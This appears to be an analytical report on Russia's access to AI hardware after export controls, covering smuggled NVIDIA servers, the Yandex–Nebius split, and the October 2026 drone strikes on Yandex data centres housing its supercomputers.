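In March 2022 the Russian government legalised parallel imports, meaning goods brought in through third countries without the maker's consent. The best-documented route for AI hardware ran through Malaysia and India. Bloomberg, citing customs data, reported in October 2024 that the Mumbai drug company Shreya Life Sciences had sent Russia 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers, worth about $300 million, between April and August of that year.

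That model holds eight H100-class GPUs. If every server was full, the shipments contained almost 8,900 GPUs, with about 18 times the 16-bit speed of Chervonenkis. One middleman would have brought in more than twice as many GPUs in five months as Yandex had in all three of its machines. Customs records do not show who ended up using the GPUs, which may have been spread across dozens of small clusters or re-exported.

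The price is also surprising, at about $270,000 per server. That is roughly what such a machine cost in the West, so most of any mark-up must have been added after the servers entered Russia. Prices for restricted goods in general rose much more. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese exporters charged Russian buyers 87% more for export-controlled goods in 2024 than in 2021, while their prices to other countries rose by 9%.

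Chips have continued to reach Russia since then. In its entry for a 2025/2026 industry award, the Russian cloud company Selectel lists H200s and H100s among the GPUs it added to its service. NVIDIA began shipping the H100 only after it had stopped selling to Russia, so every H100 there came through third parties.

Russian server makers depend on the same supply. In February 2026 RDW Computers (2026) announced a Russian-brand server with Intel processors, NVIDIA's NVLink and room for four accelerators. The company argued that four were enough for the vast majority of organisations working with AI. That is plausible for running a model or adapting it to a customer's data, but it suggests few of RDW's customers plan to train a large model from scratch.

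Russian companies can also get around the controls by renting GPUs abroad, because the controls apply to shipments of hardware, and remote access to a computer has generally not counted as an export. Amazon, Microsoft and Google stopped taking new Russian cloud customers in March 2022, but providers in China and elsewhere remained an option. There are no public figures for how much computing Russian companies rent from them.

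Russian-made chips are not a realistic substitute. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the country's best processors, Elbrus and Baikal, until it cut off Russian customers in 2022. Russia's largest chipmaker, Mikron, mostly works at 90 nanometres or coarser, a technology from the early 2000s, while the A100 is a 7-nanometre chip.

### Did the controls starve Russian AI or raise its costs?

The Indian shipments are the strongest evidence that the controls mainly raised costs. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* describes a Russian plan for up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s. Shreya's servers alone could have held nearly enough GPUs for the smallest of the ten.

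But no machine of that size is publicly known, and 8,900 GPUs were few by 2024 standards. The American company xAI opened its Colossus cluster that year with 100,000 H100s. Smugglers can sell servers one lorryload at a time, but a large cluster also needs matching network equipment, spare parts and engineers who can get help from the manufacturer. Buyers will also hesitate to design a data centre for deliveries they can't count on.

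Borrowing was also expensive in Russia, where the central bank kept its main interest rate at 21% from October 2024 to June 2025. That would have discouraged investment in data centres even without an embargo. The controls probably prevented Russia from building very large clusters, but companies willing to pay could still get hundreds or even thousands of chips. Yandex's use of open Chinese models is consistent with limited access to chips, though companies with plenty of GPUs use them too.

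The break-up of Yandex helps separate the effect of the controls from that of money. Until 2024 the whole group belonged to Yandex N.V., a Dutch-registered company listed on Nasdaq. In July 2024 Yandex N.V. finished selling the Russian business, including the three supercomputers and the Yandex name, to a group of Russian managers and investors. The price was about 475 billion roubles (a little over $5 billion), roughly half the market value, because the Russian government demanded a steep discount from departing foreign owners. The former parent kept a data centre in Finland and several young businesses, and renamed itself Nebius Group.

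Nebius grew quickly. Its ISEG2 machine, at a data centre on a former NATO base in Iceland, entered the TOP500 list at 13th in June 2025, when Chervonenkis was 79th. ISEG2 scored 202.4 petaflop/s, 9.4 times as much as Chervonenkis, and its core count implies 4,992 H200s. The Moscow Times reported Nebius's claim that ISEG2 was the most powerful commercially available system in Europe. By then Nebius could raise money in New York, had NVIDIA as a shareholder and sold to Western customers, so access to chips was only one of its advantages.

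Nebius's earlier cluster, ISEG, is a fairer comparison with Chervonenkis. TOP500's *Nebius* shows that ISEG, the company's first cluster, ranked 16th in November 2023, eight months before the sale was complete. It had about 1,520 H100s, slightly fewer GPUs than Chervonenkis, but more than twice the Linpack score. Nebius and the Russian business still had the same parent at the time, and the Russian business brought in more than 95% of the group's revenue. The Russian business had far more money for GPUs, but the new cluster went to Nebius, which could legally buy H100s.

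## The drone strikes of October 2026 and the fate of the machines

In October 2026 Yandex lost the use of the A100s it already had. Between 8 and 11 October drones hit three of its six data centres, including the two that housed its supercomputers. On 26 October the company said that Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov had survived and that it was setting them up elsewhere. By early December it had not announced that any of them was running again.

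### Three strikes in four days

The first drones reached Sasovo in the early hours of Thursday 8 October. The data centre there occupies part of the Sasta machine-tool plant, which has been under British sanctions since 2024 because of its work for Russia's defence sector. Yandex had said publicly in 2021 that two of its supercomputers were there, and in September 2026 staff showed off the centre's equipment and said where they worked, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026).

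Yandex told the news outlet RBC that a drone attack had started a fire, that part of the infrastructure was affected and that nobody was hurt. The whole site stopped operating. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026) pointed out that the news agency Interfax carried almost the same statement, but with "an incident occurred" instead of any mention of the drones or the fire.

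Users first had trouble with Yandex's file storage and documents. The failures then spread to its email and to outside companies, including the phone operator MegaFon, Russian Railways and T-Bank. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* suggests that Yandex may have caused some of the failures by shifting work onto its other data centres. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, put connectivity on Yandex's network at around 70% of normal. That figure measures how much of the network outsiders could reach, so it doesn't mean that Yandex had lost 30% of its computing power.

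The following night drones hit Yandex's largest data centre, in Kaluga, south-west of Moscow. Several modules stopped operating, and Yandex said part of the infrastructure was "disabled". None of the three supercomputers was there.

Drones struck the Vladimir data center next, on the night of 10–11 October, and Yandex suspended all operations at the site. Monitoring channels reported problems with more than 80 of Yandex Cloud's services and components, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Drone attack shuts down Yandex data center in Vladimir, disrupts cloud services* (2026). Alice, the music service and video calls also failed, as did the YandexGPT API, through which other companies' software uses Yandex's language models. The API also depends on databases and network services, many of which were down too, so its failure doesn't show that Galushkin had been running those models.

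By 23 October, drones had gone on to hit a data centre belonging to Sber, the bank that owns the two Christofari supercomputers, and a server farm of the social network VKontakte, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). The attacks covered five Russian regions and caused persistent failures in payments and navigation.

### The reasons each side gave

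President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said on 9 October that Ukraine had struck another Russian data centre as a "symmetrical response" to attacks on its own digital infrastructure. A few hours after the fire in Sasovo, Andriy Kovalenko, a former Ukrainian security official, wrote, "Two can play that game." Russia had begun its attacks on 23 September, when strikes cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. By 8 October, Russian forces had damaged or destroyed data centres of at least eight companies. Russia's Defence Ministry called the campaign a "forced digital detox" and claimed that the centres processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian army.

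Ukraine did not officially comment on the Sasovo strike at the time, and had not confirmed the Vladimir strike on the day it happened. The target at Sasovo could have been the machine-tool plant, but that is less likely because two more Yandex data centres were hit in the next three nights. The plant may still have been an additional reason to strike Sasovo first.

It is unclear whether Ukraine was aiming at Russian AI. Zelenskyy's stated reason was retaliation, and the Kaluga site had none of the three supercomputers. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) places the attacks in a wider campaign, which had not previously included data centres, against the infrastructure of Russia's largest businesses. The supercomputers may have been in buildings that Ukraine wanted to hit for other reasons.

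Russian officials said little about the damage. The Defence Ministry reported intercepting drones over several regions that night, including Ryazan, where Sasovo is. According to ServerNews (2026), Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development, later said that Yandex had quickly moved its key systems to reserve sites prepared in advance, and that his ministry had helped it find more sites. The two ministries also discussed how to protect data centres from further attacks.

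### Were the machines damaged?

On the day of the first strike, Yandex declined to tell Reuters whether the supercomputers were damaged. It did not comment on their condition for more than two weeks, then said it could not determine whether the damaged equipment at Sasovo could be restored.

T-invariant, an independent science news outlet, interviewed four computing specialists, who were all convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. Meduza republished T-invariant's article on 15 October as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026).

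The specialists' main argument was that smoke can reach machines the flames never touch, because the cooling fans draw in air from outside. Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, so it can bridge the narrow gaps between the metal tracks on a server's circuit board, cause short circuits and burn out the board. Smoke also corrodes metal connections. The specialists said that liquid cooling, which Yandex had started to introduce in the summer of 2026, gives better protection in a fire, but they doubted that the company had converted all its sites. They thought cleaning could take months.

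Smoke could well have damaged the servers, but only if the fans were still running when it arrived. Yandex Cloud reported a power outage on the day of the Sasovo strike and power disruptions at Vladimir. If the power failed early, the fans would have stopped and drawn in little smoke. Soot can't short-circuit a board that has no power, so staff could have cleaned the servers before switching them back on. Part of the Sasovo site could also recirculate indoor air, as it did on hot days, which would have reduced the smoke drawn in if somebody switched to it in time.

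The specialists knew the cooling design but apparently didn't know which parts of the buildings had burned or how close the supercomputers were to those parts. Some Ukrainian outlets went further and reported that Galushkin had been destroyed, which would have been very hard to establish from outside.

Yandex stayed silent until 26 October, when it said that the strikes had damaged none of the three machines and that it had moved them out and was deploying them at new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). Unlike the specialists, Yandex could inspect the hardware. But it also had reasons to play down any damage, because its customers and shareholders were worried and the country was at war.

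On 10 November Yandex said that it could not restore 2.84% of customers' data in Yandex Cloud, because of "critical damage to equipment" and because those customers had no backups on the platform. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at up to roughly 100,000 terabytes. So the strikes wrecked some hardware, though this doesn't contradict the statement about the supercomputers, since the ruined storage may have been in other halls or in Kaluga. There is still reason for caution about that statement, because Yandex could hardly have hidden the data loss from its customers, while few people outside the company would notice if twenty of Chervonenkis's 199 servers never came back.

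The independent evidence doesn't establish whether the strikes damaged the machines. The Insider found the Sasovo fire on maps from FIRMS, NASA's satellite fire-detection system, which confirms that there was a fire at the location of the plant and data centre shortly after 2 a.m. But even the sharper of FIRMS's main sensors has a resolution of about 375 metres, which is too coarse to show which hall was burning or whether smoke got into a server. Eyewitness photographs show smoke and flames from outside, and there are no public pictures of the three machines after the strikes.

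Most of the hardware probably survived. If all three clusters had been ruined, Yandex would have had little reason to promise that they would return to work, when it could have stayed silent. It made the stronger claim that the machines were undamaged while it was still reassembling them. Some faults caused by soot or corrosion appear only after weeks of use, so the company may not have known whether that was true.

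### How hard would the chips be to replace?

T-invariant warned that replacing damaged NVIDIA chips could take years because equipment was scarce. Experts cited by the newspaper Kommersant thought that replacing the damaged equipment at Yandex's data centres would take about six months. Both estimates may be reasonable, since most of that equipment was probably ordinary servers and storage, which are easier to buy than NVIDIA chips.

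Yandex would not need to buy anything to replace a few dead GPUs. The A100s in these servers are separate modules on a shared board, so engineers can move working ones from a ruined server to another. Chervonenkis would then run with fewer nodes. Losing 20 of the 199 would reduce its speed by about 10%.

Money would not be the main obstacle to replacing the whole machine. About 500 H100s, which fit in 63 servers, would match the 16-bit speed of Chervonenkis's 1,592 A100s. At about $270,000 each, the price in Indian customs data for 2024, the servers would cost $17 million, excluding the network and any mark-up inside Russia. Yandex invested 115 billion roubles, about $1.4 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, according to 东方财富网's *俄罗斯Yandex因数据中心遭袭击撤回2026年业绩指引* (2026). Even at three times the customs price, the servers would cost less than 4% of that investment.

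The supply is harder to judge. At the rate Shreya Life Sciences shipped servers to Russia in 2024, 63 of them would have taken about nine days, so "years" looks too pessimistic. But press coverage had exposed that route, and a buyer as prominent as Yandex is riskier for a middleman than an unknown company. If 500 H100s were easy to get, Yandex would probably also have bought them long before the strikes, though it may have done so without disclosing it.

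### Moving a supercomputer

Yandex told the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) that the three machines are independent clusters and that it would spread them across different sites. Separating them has little downside, because they never worked as one computer, and it means a single strike can no longer stop both Chervonenkis and Lyapunov. According to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026), the company said the new sites are more secure but did not say where they are.

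Transport is the easy part of relocating the machines. NVIDIA's own eight-GPU A100 server weighs 123 kilograms. If Yandex's weigh about the same, the 199 servers of Chervonenkis total 24 tonnes and all 472 servers in the three machines total 58 tonnes, which a handful of lorries could carry.

The new hall then needs enough electricity and cooling. Each of Chervonenkis's servers probably draws more than 4 kilowatts at full load. Many ordinary data centres supply only 5 to 10 kilowatts to each rack, enough for one or two of these servers, so Yandex would need a hundred racks or more unless it found a hall with a stronger supply. Yandex's remaining data centres would be the natural choice for Chervonenkis and Galushkin, because the company designed both machines' servers to run in the warm air of its halls.

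Reconnecting the network is likely to take longer than moving the servers. In NVIDIA's design, every GPU has its own InfiniBand adapter. If Yandex followed it, engineers have to reconnect 1,592 cables between the servers and the switches, and perhaps at least as many between the switches. They then have to test every link, because dust on an optical connector can cause faults and these connectors may have been near a fire.

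Yandex can disperse only some of its hardware. After Ukrainian strikes on its large warehouses, the online retailer Wildberries decided to spread its stock across smaller ones, and Meduza suggested that Yandex might do the same with its data centres. That works for websites and stored files, but the machines in a training cluster have to exchange corrections after every step, so Chervonenkis needs to stay in one place, where it remains a single target. A few European data centres are in Cold War shelters, and Ukraine is moving some of its equipment underground, but Yandex has not said it is doing either.

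CNews (2026) noted that Yandex gave no restart date on 26 October, although Kommersant (2026) reported that the machines would start work soon. On 2 December Vedomosti (2026) published Yandex's account of the recovery, in which it said access to files on its Disk storage service was 99.99% restored. By then, neither Yandex nor the press had reported that the supercomputers had restarted.

### The cost to Yandex

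If all three machines were still idle on 5 December, they had been out of action together for 55 days. At 40% utilisation, they could have performed about 2.2 × 10^24 operations in that time, seven times as many as the main training of AliceAI-Foundation took. This is an upper estimate of the training Yandex lost, because the clusters also served its products and it may have other GPUs. The outage came at a bad time, because Yandex had released AliceAI-Foundation only in September and the reasoning model it was preparing for will need much more computing.

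The financial damage is more visible, but still hard to measure. Yandex made all its cloud services free until the end of October. On 29 October it withdrew its 2026 forecasts of about 20% revenue growth and adjusted EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) of about 350 billion roubles, according to Meduza's *Yandex withdraws annual revenue forecast after Ukrainian strikes on data centers* (2026). The company blamed "additional external factors" after the attacks.

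The strikes may not be the only reason Yandex withdrew its financial forecasts. Anadolu Ajansı's *Yandex, veri merkezlerine saldırıların ardından finansal tahminlerini geri çekti* (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue grew by only 12%, to 411 billion roubles. That quarter ended a week before the first strike, so Yandex may already have been struggling to reach 20% growth for the year.

Investors took the news fairly calmly. The shares fell by more than 3% on the day of the Sasovo strike and only slightly when the company withdrew its forecasts, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026). Yandex said it did not intend to revise its development plans for its main businesses. It also said it had paid for spare capacity and equipment before the attacks and would not increase capital spending in 2026.
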